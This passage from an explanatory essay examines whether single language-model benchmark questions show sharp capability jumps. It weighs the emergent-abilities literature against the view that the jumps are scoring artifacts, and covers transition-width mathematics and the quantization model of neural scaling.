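# Whether single benchmark questions show sharp capability transitions

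## What it means for one question to show a sharp transition

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers train these models on very large amounts of text and then test them on benchmarks, which are collections of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Larger models with more training generally do better, and much of that improvement is gradual. On some benchmarks, though, several successively larger models score no better than guessing, and then the next larger one does well. Researchers have argued since 2022 about what causes these jumps. Much of the argument is about whether a model's chance of answering a single benchmark question correctly rises gradually or suddenly as models grow.

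The token loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token, so a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 and a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3. Averaged over a large body of text, the loss falls smoothly with model size, training data and compute (the number of arithmetic operations in training, or FLOP), and the curve very nearly follows a power law. The fitted formula is called a scaling law. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) contrasts these smooth curves with the results of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 family of models, on three-digit addition. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable weights of the network) got less than 1% of the sums right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. The paper compares this contrast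 to the weather, which is harder to predict for one day than for a season's average.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the jumps their usual name and definition. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near random up to some critical scale and then climbs well above it. Many of the paper's examples come from BIG-bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks. On the BIG-bench arithmetic task, GPT-3 rose above near-random performance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. As Wei and colleagues point out, the threshold therefore depends on more than the task.

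BIG-bench also supplied the first number for how jumpy a task is, under the ungainly name of breakthroughness. List a task's scores in order of model size as y₁, y₂ and so on. Then

$$\text{breakthroughness} = \pm\,\frac{\max_i y_i - \min_i y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}_i\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}},$$

with a plus sign if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst. It is the total gain divided by a typical step. A companion measure, linearity, puts the mean in place of the median, so that one giant step inflates the denominator and lowers the score. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the breakthroughness is 8.5. The linearity is about 2.1. An even climb through the same range would score 3 on both.

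Breakthroughness depends on how densely the model sizes are sampled as well as on how abruptly the ability arrives. If a fifth model, between the last two in size, scored 55%, the breakthroughness would fall from 8.5 to about 3.3, even though nothing about the task had changed. The samples are often sparse. For example, the three models in Google's PaLM family have 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters.

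More recent work has not resolved the puzzle. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Some of the other 28 got worse with scale, some rose and fell, and some were too noisy to interpret. They can't all be counted as emergent, because "breakthrough" is only one of the five kinds of irregularity. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), choosing the metric carefully removes some of the irregularity but not all of it.

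### Where in the model or the score the jump sits

"The model suddenly got it" can refer to at least five different quantities. An item is one benchmark question with its own scoring rule, such as "What is 317 plus 486?" A model might write its answer as three tokens, 8, 0 and 3.

The deepest level is whatever computation inside the network produces the sum, if there is an identifiable one. It may form gradually or quickly, and a benchmark score doesn't measure it directly. The next level is the token losses. If the model gives the three correct digits probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, their losses are about 0.11, 0.22 and 0.11. The product of the three probabilities, about 65%, is the success probability, the chance that one sampled answer is correct. A scoring rule then turns an answer into a mark. Exact match gives 1 if the whole answer is right and 0 otherwise, so 802 and "banana" both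 get 0. Finally, the benchmark reports an aggregate score, the mean of the marks over all its items.

Of these layers, the item's mark is useless for judging sharpness. Evaluators often have the model always write its most probable token, which makes its answer deterministic and its mark either 0 or 1. The mark can then change only by a jump, when the right token becomes more probable than every alternative. Every item that a model family learns is perfectly sharp in this sense, even if the underlying probabilities rose gradually over a thousandfold increase in compute. A claim that a single question shows a sharp transition is therefore informative only if it concerns the success probability, the token loss or the underlying mechanism.

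Scoring multiple-choice questions involves an extra step that weakens the correlation between performance and compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from the log-probability of the correct choice, through its probability relative to the other listed choices, to the 0-or-1 mark. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of items had a correlation above 0.75 between log-probability and compute. After rescaling over the listed choices, only 40% had a correlation that high, and the final mark tracked compute even less well. The rescaling brings in the probabilities of the wrong answers, which fluctuate differently with scale. The final mark can therefore change erratically with scale even when the log-probability of the correct choice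 changes smoothly.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues found that on six BIG-bench tasks that they counted as emergent, the loss on the correct answers kept improving among small models whose scores stayed near chance. On the three tasks where the model had to write out its answer, the loss curve also bent at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply.

### Along which axis

The "scale" on the curve's horizontal axis may be training steps, training data, model size or compute. A jump along one of these does not imply a jump along another.

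The most important distinction is between training steps and model size. A curve over training steps follows one network as its weights change gradually. A curve over model sizes connects the final results of separate training runs, so a 13-billion-parameter network and a 175-billion-parameter one on the same curve share only a training recipe. Suppose every model in a family learns to answer a question within a few hundred steps, some early in training and some late. Accuracy jumps sharply during each run, but the plot against model size is flat because every finished model scores 100%. Ganguli and colleagues made this distinction in 2022, noting that sudden improvement during a single run, which researchers had seen on small algorithmic tasks and named "grokking", was similar behaviour on a different axis.

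Researchers usually plot one training run per model size, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) observe in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. Some of any jump in performance between neighbouring sizes may therefore be due to chance differences in the initial weights or the order of the training data.

Models trained with similar amounts of compute can also differ greatly in size. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter of the parameters of its predecessor Gopher but took a similar amount of compute to train. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-bench tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beats chance while the 137-billion LaMDA and the 175-billion GPT-3 do not, although PaLM 62B also used less training compute. If these three models were plotted by either parameter count or training compute, the ability would seem to disappear with scale.

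Some researchers use the model's average loss as the axis instead, to compare models of different sizes. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, using copies saved at many points in training. Models of different sizes made similar predictions when their average loss on held-out text was similar. If that holds generally, a jump at a given loss during one training run should also appear when comparing finished models of different sizes, at the size that reaches that loss. This has to be shown for each item. Lourie and colleagues found that even the shape of the trend can depend on the set-up. Performance on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean scaling law in another's.

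### Sharp means narrow

A network's output probabilities are a continuous function of its weights, and so is the loss on any token. Zhao and colleagues use this fact to build a continuous stand-in for exact match. They take the loss on the worst token of the answer, which is continuous because it is the maximum of several continuous functions. The loss therefore has no true discontinuity during training, and any apparent jump would become gradual with finer checkpoints and smaller steps. Strict continuity does not apply to model size, because parameters come in whole numbers, but few people expect one extra parameter to take a model from guessing to expert performance.

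Wei addresses this objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He replies that the flat stretch before the rise is what matters, because extrapolating from it gives no warning, and that some behaviours are unpredictable even from models with half the compute. This is a better claim than "discontinuous" because it includes a number. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph *From Approximation to Emergence*, takes the same approach formally by fixing the sequence of models, the distribution of questions and the metric, accepting that every finite curve is smooth, and estimating how wide the transition is.

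The transition width is the factor of scale, or the number of training steps, over which a quantity makes most of its change, from 10% to 90% of the way unless stated otherwise. S-shaped curves known in biochemistry as Hill functions show how width relates to slope. They have the form xⁿ/(Kⁿ + xⁿ), where K is the midpoint and n sets the steepness. *Sharpness characterizes Hill functions* (2026) defines sharpness as the greatest slope against the logarithm of x, which for these curves is n/4. The 10% to 90% width is a factor of 81 to the power 1/n, so the transition takes an 81-fold increase in scale when n = 1, a factor of 3 when n = 4, and a factor of about 1.25 when n = 20. Neither the sharpness nor the width depends on the units used to measure compute.

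For the same models answering the same question, the width of the transition depends on whether it is measured in loss, probability or the 0-or-1 mark. Suppose the loss on a one-token answer falls in a straight line from 6 to 0 over six doublings of compute. The loss goes from 10% to 90% of its total change over 4.8 doublings. The probability of the token starts at 0.25% and goes from 10% to 90% in only 2.2 doublings, while the 0-or-1 mark flips at a single point.

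How sharp a transition looks also depends on whether compute is plotted on a linear or a logarithmic axis. If the probability of success rises in direct proportion to compute, from nearly zero to 100% at 10²⁴ FLOP, a linear plot shows a straight line. On a logarithmic axis that starts at 10²⁰ FLOP, the same curve stays at or below 10% for the first three of the four tenfold steps, then climbs to 100% during the last. A logarithmic axis can also make a rise look more gradual. If the probability rises from 10% to 90% between 10²¹ and 10²² FLOP, the rise takes up a quarter of the logarithmic plot's width but less than 1% of the linear plot's, where it looks like a near-vertical line at the left edge.

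Critics have objected that most of the 2022 plots have logarithmic axes. Wei answers that GPT-3's arithmetic spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on a linear axis, and that a logarithmic axis is natural because developers scale models by multiplying. The second argument seems right for comparisons between models, since someone deciding whether to train a model with ten times the compute wants to know how much that increase would improve it. Within one training run, the choice of axis is less obvious. A change between steps 100 and 1,000 spans a factor of ten but less than 1% of a 100,000-step run. *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking* (2024) proposes both a relative and an absolute measure for such cases, and there is no harm in reporting both.

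### What averaging does to a curve

Nearly all the evidence for jumps comes from aggregate scores, so it matters what an aggregate can reveal about its items. Write sᵢ(x) for the success probability on item i at scale x, and A(x) for the mean over N items. The slope of a mean is the mean of the slopes:

$$A'(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i'(x)\;\le\;\max_i s_i'(x).$$

The aggregate therefore cannot be steeper at any scale than its steepest item, provided both are plotted on the same vertical axis. Likewise, the aggregate's gain between two models cannot exceed the largest gain on a single item. When GPT-3's expected score on three-digit addition rises by 72 points between 13 and 175 billion parameters, the success probability on at least one sum must have risen by at least 72 points. The larger model is more than 13 times the size of the smaller one, so this comparison gives little information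 about the width of the transition.

A gradual rise in an aggregate score does not show whether the individual items improve gradually or abruptly. If 100 items each flip from 0 to 1 at their own compute thresholds, and those thresholds are spread evenly, in the logarithm of compute, over a factor of 1,000, the aggregate gains one point each time compute grows by about 7%, or about ten points per doubling. Going from 10% to 90% takes about 250 times as much compute, even though each item's transition has zero width. This is in essence how the quantization model of neural scaling gets smooth curves from sudden gains. If the same thresholds instead fall within a factor of 2, the aggregate goes from 0 to 100 within one doubling, and a developer who doubles compute between models sees total failure followed by total success. The items are equally sharp in both cases, so the steepness of the aggregate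 mostly reflects the spread of their thresholds.

Averaging over models can also hide sharp transitions. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that pooled thousands of openly available models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is good evidence against a threshold shared by all model families, but it does little to rule out jumps within each family, since pooling would blur jumps at different model sizes into a gentle slope.

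The inequality rules out a sharp aggregate with gradual items, as long as both are measured in the same quantity. The combination can appear when the quantities differ, for example when a steep curve of exact-match scores is compared with a gentle curve of token losses. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* gives the example of an athlete in training, whose jump height grows steadily while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. The 2023 paper that called emergent abilities a "mirage" relies on this kind of change in quantity.

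The other way is for items to move in opposite directions. Cancellation cannot make the aggregate steeper than its steepest item, but it can hide the early movement and make the rest look sudden. For example, over three tenfold increases in compute, the success probability on one item might climb steadily from 20% to 80%, while on another it falls steadily from 60% to 20% over the first two increases and recovers to 40% over the third. Their mean stays at 40% for the first hundredfold increase in compute, then rises to 60% over the last tenfold increase. Its slope never exceeds the first item's 20 points per tenfold increase, yet its 10% to 90% width is a factor of about 6, against 250 for the first item. Measured as slope divided by total rise, the aggregate is three times as sharp as the first item. If every item ends higher than it began, the aggregate cannot be sharper than the sharpest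 item by this measure.

At least one real case looks like this. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, scored 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and sorted the questions into ten groups by difficulty. As scale increased, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, dipped and rose again. The early changes roughly cancelled out, so the overall score stayed flat until performance on both groups was rising. One of the hard questions asks which way heat doesn't flow, and the smaller models tended to prefer an answer that would be right without the "doesn't".

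Wu and Lo's sorting calls for some caution because they defined difficulty by the performance of the models below the jump. If those models' guessing habits happened to favour the right letter on a question, it would count as easy, then seem to get harder once the habit faded. They grouped questions because results on individual ones were too noisy to interpret. Their curves show that performance on different parts of a benchmark can move in opposite directions, but only for groups of about 1,400 questions.

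## The view that all-or-nothing scoring makes gradual progress look sudden

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring rule. They start from the observation that average loss falls smoothly with scale. If the loss on each token of an answer also falls smoothly, so does the chance of getting that token wrong. A scoring rule that requires every token to be right, or gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none, turns this steady improvement into a long run of zeros followed by a climb. Changing the metric can make an emergent ability appear or disappear, even with the same models and outputs.

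In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer calls the metrics that produce jumps "very harsh judges" and concludes that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". Schaeffer's paper is more cautious. It explicitly leaves open that language models may have emergent abilities, and claims only that some of the earlier reports look like mirages.

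### Three tests of the idea

The most direct test used arithmetic, where GPT-3 had its best-known jump. Schaeffer and colleagues had four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. Scored by exact match, performance jumped as models grew when the answer was four or five digits long. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to get the right answer. The jump disappeared, and performance improved steadily with model size. Roughly as predicted, accuracy fell geometrically with answer length, while edit distance grew in proportion to it. Four models are few for judging smoothness, though, and the largest is 26 times the size of the next.

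Most other model families with claimed emergent abilities were private, so the researchers used published BIG-bench results for the second test. They reasoned that jumps caused by the models themselves should appear under any reasonable metric. They measured breakthroughness, which they called the "emergence score", and found possible emergence under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, and exact string match and multiple choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases. Multiple choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise.

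The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how often BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics. If most tasks use them, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Holding the task fixed and changing the metric is more informative, and Schaeffer and colleagues did this for Google's LaMDA models. When they took tasks with a jump under multiple choice grade and switched to the Brier score, the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the right answer, the jumps disappeared. They also warn that some jumps may be luck, since BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which gives researchers many combinations to search.

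In the third test, the researchers created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results when they had other networks classify several handwritten characters and gave credit only if all were right. A harsh metric is therefore enough to create a jump, although the image experiments don't show whether this happened in language models.

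### What answer length does to the curve

The argument rests on a short calculation. Suppose the loss on each token of the right answer falls towards zero as a power law, *cN*⁻ᵃ, where *N* is the model's size, *c* is the loss at *N* = 1 and *a* sets how fast the loss falls. Loss is minus the logarithm of probability, so the model gives each correct token a probability of exp(−*cN*⁻ᵃ). An answer of *L* tokens is right only if every token is right, which gives a success probability of

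$$P(N)=\left(e^{-cN^{-a}}\right)^{L}=e^{-LcN^{-a}}.$$

With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the formula gives these success probabilities:

| Model size *N* | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Ten-token answer | 0.00005 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The ten-token row is the one-token row moved two columns to the right, so making the answer ten times as long has the same effect on the score as making the model 100 times smaller. The ten-token row looks like an emergent ability because the score is almost nothing at size 1, 4% at size 10 and 37% at size 100.

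*P* reaches 10% when the total loss on the answer, *LcN*⁻ᵃ, is 2.303, and 90% when that loss is 0.105. Between these points the loss has to fall by a factor of 21.9, so the model has to grow by a factor of 21.9 to the power 1/*a*, or about 480 when *a* = 0.5. This growth factor does not depend on *L* or *c*. Longer answers therefore delay the rise, with *P* staying near zero until it begins, but they do not make the rise narrower on a logarithmic axis.

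In the same model, the expected share of correct tokens follows the one-token curve regardless of answer length, so it also needs a 480-fold increase in size to rise from 10% to 90%. Between sizes 1 and 100, the share of correct tokens rises from 37% to 90%, while exact match on ten-token answers rises from nearly 0 to 37%. Exact match looks more sudden because this range covers an earlier part of its rise.

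Windows on Theory gives the example of tossing several coins. As the chance of heads on each coin rises, the chance that all of them come up heads rises much more sharply. With ten coins, the chance of ten heads goes from 10% to 90% while the chance for each coin goes only from 79% to 99%. This comparison plots the result against the chance of heads on one coin, not against model size. Under a power law, raising token accuracy from 79% to 99% takes the same 480-fold increase in model size as raising it from 10% to 90%.

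The curve also rises much more abruptly at the start than at the end. With *a* = 0.5, going from 1% to 10% success takes a 4-fold increase in model size, going from 10% to 50% takes an 11-fold increase, and going from 50% to 90% takes a 43-fold increase. This may be part of why emergent abilities look so striking in model families whose largest model has only just begun to succeed.

A larger *a* makes the rise narrower. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition went from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If all the sums were equally hard, the total loss on an answer fell by a factor of 11, from 2.5 to 0.22, while the model grew by a factor of 13. This requires an *a* of about 0.93. The same curve gives a score of about 0.5% at 6 billion parameters, in line with the scores of under 1% for the smaller models. So one smooth power law can reproduce both the jump and the near-zero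 scores before it, but only if it is steep. The average loss on ordinary text falls by far less than a factor of 11 between those two models. The scoring rule therefore explains the near-zero scores, but not why the loss on sums fell so fast.

### Test sets too small to register low success rates

Under the formula, the probability of success is never exactly zero, but a test can easily measure it as zero. A benchmark of 100 questions cannot record a score between 0 and 1%. In the ten-token example, a model of size 2 has about a 0.085% chance of answering each question correctly, so it has a 92% chance of getting all 100 wrong. It would need about 1,200 questions to get one right on average, and a model of size 1 would need about 22,000.

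Schaeffer and colleagues call this a lack of resolution and give it as the second cause of apparent emergence. They generated more arithmetic problems and found that every GPT-3 model they tested beat chance, even by exact match. The smaller models had seemed unable to do the sums, but they were getting a few of them right. (A third cause is having too few large models, which leaves the rise itself poorly sampled.)

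Berti and colleagues object that these results are plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% look like one more modest step. They ask whether this isn't a significant jump. It is, and a larger test doesn't make it less steep, but the extra questions help with prediction. In the example with *a* = 0.5, a model with 0.1% success needs to be only 2.25 times larger to reach 1%. Someone who can measure both rates can extrapolate a trend, while someone with a 100-question test would probably see no right answers from the smaller model and perhaps one from the larger. Later researchers have measured even lower rates by sampling many answers to each question.

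### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that every token has the same loss curve, that errors are independent, and that the loss falls to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

For a single question, whether token errors are independent matters less than it might seem. The probability of a fully correct answer is exactly the probability that the first token is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given a correct first token, and so on. Errors after the first mistake don't affect the score, because exact match already gives 0. For example, *The Deterministic Horizon*, a 2026 paper on long reasoning tasks, reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. The higher rate makes bad answers worse, but it doesn't make fully correct answers any rarer.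 The simple product no longer gives the probability of a correct answer when a model reasons at length before answering, since many different chains of reasoning can lead to the same correct answer.

Dependence matters more for averages over many questions, because some questions are hard at every token and others easy throughout. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models about 200,000 prompts on eight kinds of repetitive task, such as adding long numbers or reversing a list. They found that a constant, independent error rate per token does not fit the data well. In their formula, small errors in how the model attends to earlier tokens build up until they cross a threshold, and accuracy depends on a noise rate multiplied by the square of the task's length. The formula fits most tasks closely but fails completely on one. If the noise rate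 fell as a power of model size, longer tasks would again shift the curve without narrowing it. The width result may therefore hold even where independence fails, but Raju and Netrapalli did not test this, because they varied task length and not model scale.

Real tokens do not share one loss curve either. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models look up numbers in a list, one per turn, and keep a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. Part of the decline came from the models' own earlier mistakes, but some remained when the researchers replaced earlier answers with correct ones. Later steps can therefore be harder than earlier ones, which delays success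 on long answers by more than the formula predicts.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that a long text contains a few key tokens with high error rates, among many that are easy to predict from what comes just before. If so, *L* should count only the key tokens, and a page-long answer with three of them would behave much like a three-token answer. Different values of *c* do not affect the width, because only their sum enters the formula. If the exponents differ, the width lies between the values that the largest and smallest exponents would give.

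Assuming that loss falls to zero is reasonable for arithmetic, where there is one right answer, but not for ordinary prose, where several next words may be equally good. If each token had an irreducible loss of 0.1, no model could score above 37% on a ten-token answer, or 0.7% on a fifty-token one.

Despite these problems, the formula describes some benchmarks well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted the same form to average accuracy on 12 benchmarks, with training compute in place of model size and multiple-choice scores rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. They fitted it to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school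 maths problems. The researchers do not yet know why the form works. A good fit to average accuracy also does not show that each question follows the same curve.

### Objections about what to measure

None of the main critics disputes the algebra, but they disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about which metric measures the ability. Wei accepts that some abilities look emergent under exact match and smooth under another metric, but argues that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for it would be arbitrary. Schaeffer and colleagues largely concede this. They write that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that people who prefer a harsh one may need a lot of test data.

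Token edit distance is an especially weak measure of arithmetic skill. In an example from Berti and colleagues, a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Wu and Lo tried edit distance on a BIG-bench task of unscrambling words, and found that it barely separated easy questions from hard ones and did not correlate closely with exact match. In the simple model, both metrics are functions of the same token loss, so either would predict the other. In practice, a model can probably reduce its edit distance by learning what answers usually look like, without getting much closer to a correct one. The loss on the correct answer measures skill more directly.

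Wei would highly value a smooth metric that could predict exact-match scores from small models, but had seen no substantial evidence of one in 2023. Since then, according to *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), the DataDecide project has made several benchmarks over 80% predictable with 0.01% of the target model's compute. *DataDecide* (2025) used continuous measures, such as the average probability of the correct answer, to predict which training data would give the better large model, not the scale at which a score would start to rise. Krajewski and colleagues do predict scores, but they fitted their curves only to runs at least 5 points above chance. They can extend a rise that has begun, which is easier than predicting one from scores near chance.

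Boaz Barak accepts the mathematics of Schaeffer and colleagues, but argues on Windows on Theory that it implies jumps will remain on the tasks that matter. When a task requires a long chain of reasoning, one wrong step can ruin everything after it, so success requires getting every step right. Researchers may also not know how to break the task into simpler parts until some model has solved it. They might then be unable to predict which new tasks the next model will solve, even with a perfect forecast of its loss.

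The width result weakens this objection somewhat. Adding steps postpones success but does not by itself narrow the range of scale over which it arrives. The formula also implies that the longest answer a model gets right half the time grows in proportion to *N*ᵃ. With *a* = 0.5, a model 100 times larger can manage answers ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues derive the general relation between accuracy per step and the length of task a model can complete. A forecaster who tracked this length would see it approaching the length of a given task well before most attempts succeeded. But the forecaster would need to know how many steps the task has and how hard they are, and Barak expects that knowledge to be missing.

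Researchers also disagree about how to measure sharpness. Berti and colleagues criticise the BIG-bench analysis for counting a case as emergent only if its emergence score exceeds 100, and suggest that scores of 20 to 100 might also qualify. Their own four-model example of a clear jump scores only 8.5, so it would fail even the looser test. A lower cutoff also wouldn't change the fact that the emergence score is higher when the smaller models all perform about equally badly. For five models with sizes from 1 to 10,000, each ten times the last, and *a* = 0.5 in the formula, ten-token answers get an emergence score of about 3.5 and hundred-token answers about 12, although the two transitions have exactly the same width. The finding that few metrics show emergence therefore depends partly on the cutoff and partly on where the available models fall on the curve.

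### Objections that the underlying improvement is not smooth

Other objections challenge the premise that a continuous measure will show gradual progress. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes testing this by rescoring the benchmark with a continuous measure. If a discontinuity remains, the scoring rule cannot be the whole explanation. Wei gives a possible example of such a discontinuity, a BIG-bench task of transcribing text into the phonetic alphabet, where the loss curve has a large kink. Wei also found tasks where partial-credit metrics jump at the same scale as exact match.

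Schaeffer and colleagues offer an explanation for some of the sudden jumps seen under partial-credit scoring. BLEU and ROUGE, two common scores for generated text, give credit for overlap with a reference text but respond very unevenly to errors. BLEU, for example, usually gives 0 to a text that shares no run of four words with the reference, however many single words match. In simulations, a small change in the error rate per token produced a large change in both scores. A metric that gives partial credit can therefore still make gradual progress look sudden. This explanation does not apply to a kink in the loss itself.

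The most substantial evidence on this side comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024). They trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens, tested them on 12 English and Chinese benchmarks throughout training, and plotted the scores against the average training loss. The scores of models of different sizes fell on the same curve. On eight benchmarks, performance improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), performance stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

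To test whether scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct choice showed the same tipping point. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already improving before that point, which seems to support Schaeffer and colleagues. Du and colleagues reply that the early improvement is not progress on the task. On a four-option test, a model that always puts all its probability on A has a Brier score of 1.5, and one that gives each option 25% has a score of 0.75, though neither model's answers depend on the question. Only scores below 0.75 beat guessing, and the models did not score below 0.75 until the loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues applied similar baselines to the LaMDA results and concluded that only the largest model had beaten guessing.

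Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, reads this as a disagreement more about baselines than about continuity, which seems right for the Brier score. A score can improve smoothly and still cross from worthless to useful at one point. The same goes for the log-probability of the correct option, which can improve just because the model assigns a higher probability to every option, including the wrong ones. But the tipping point in the probability of the correct choice is harder to explain this way, because that measure is continuous and its baseline is obvious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, draws partly on Du and colleagues to conclude that metric choice explains some but not all of the reported cases.

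Du and colleagues found a tipping point at a loss of 2.2, but they describe the rise below it as gradual, so their curves show a long flat stretch followed by a slope, not a narrow transition. They applied the continuous measures only to the two multiple-choice exams, not to the maths problems, where scoring by exact match on the final answer could itself produce a floor. The cancellation that Wu and Lo found between easy and hard MMLU questions could also have kept the average flat. Because Du and colleagues averaged over more than a thousand questions on each exam, their curves cannot show whether any single question stayed flat until the loss reached 2.2.

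## The view that many sudden gains average into a smooth curve

According to the mirage argument, models improve smoothly on every token, and the scoring rule produces the jumps. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose instead that a network learns each skill suddenly, and that average loss falls smoothly only because it combines a huge number of small sudden gains. If they are right, models ordinarily learn in jumps, and averaging hides most of them.

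Michaud and colleagues argue that a model needs some procedure for addition to continue "2534 + 7261 =", because memorising every sum becomes very inefficient as the numbers grow. Likewise, it needs some physics to continue a conversation between two physicists. They conjecture that the whole task of predicting text breaks down into such pieces, each a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill. They call each piece a quantum, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in indivisible chunks. They were encouraged by research that had found circuits inside networks that carry out identifiable computations, including one kind that forms in a distinct transition during training.

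The model rests on three hypotheses. First, a network has either learned a quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which quanta it has learned. Second, some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first, so scale determines only how many it learns. Third, the frequencies with which predictions rely on the quanta follow a power law.

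### From skill frequencies to a scaling law

Number the quanta 1, 2, 3 and so on, from the most used to the least. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction needs quantum *k* is

$$p_k=\frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)},$$

where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of *k*^−(α+1) over all *k*, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that each prediction needs exactly one quantum, and has a loss of *b* before the network learns it and a lower loss of *c* afterwards. A network that has learned the first *n* quanta then has an average loss of

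$$L_n=c+(b-c)\sum_{k>n}p_k\;\approx\;c+\frac{b-c}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}.$$

Every prediction has a loss of at least *c*, and those that need a missing quantum add *b* − *c* to that. Approximating the sum with an integral from *n* to infinity gives *n*^−α/α. So the loss above *c* falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned.

For example, suppose α = 0.4, a missing quantum gives a loss of 1 bit (as guessing on a yes-or-no question does), and a learned quantum gives a loss of 0. The middle row of the table is then also the average loss in bits.

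| Quanta learned | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions still missing their quantum | 68% | 31% | 13% | 5.1% |
| Predictions that need the last quantum learned | 32% | 1.3% | 0.05% | 0.002% |

When the network learns the 100th quantum, the loss on the predictions that need it falls from 1 bit to 0. The average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits, about 0.4% of the remaining loss, which is too little to notice on a plot.

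A developer can't choose *n* directly, so the model needs a link from quanta to scale. For model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. A network with ten times as many parameters then holds ten times as many quanta, and the loss above the floor falls as *N*^−α. For training data, they assume that a network needs some fixed number τ of examples to learn a quantum. A training set of *D* examples contains about *Dp*ₖ that use quantum *k*, so the last quantum learned is the one for which *Dp*ₙ = τ. Solving for *n* gives

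$$n\propto\left(\frac{D}{\tau}\right)^{1/(\alpha+1)},\qquad L-c\propto D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}.$$

With α = 0.4, using ten times as many parameters cuts the excess loss by 60%, while using ten times as much data cuts it by 48%, because each new quantum is rarer than the last and takes more data to learn. The exponent for training steps is the same as for data if the time to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to its frequency.

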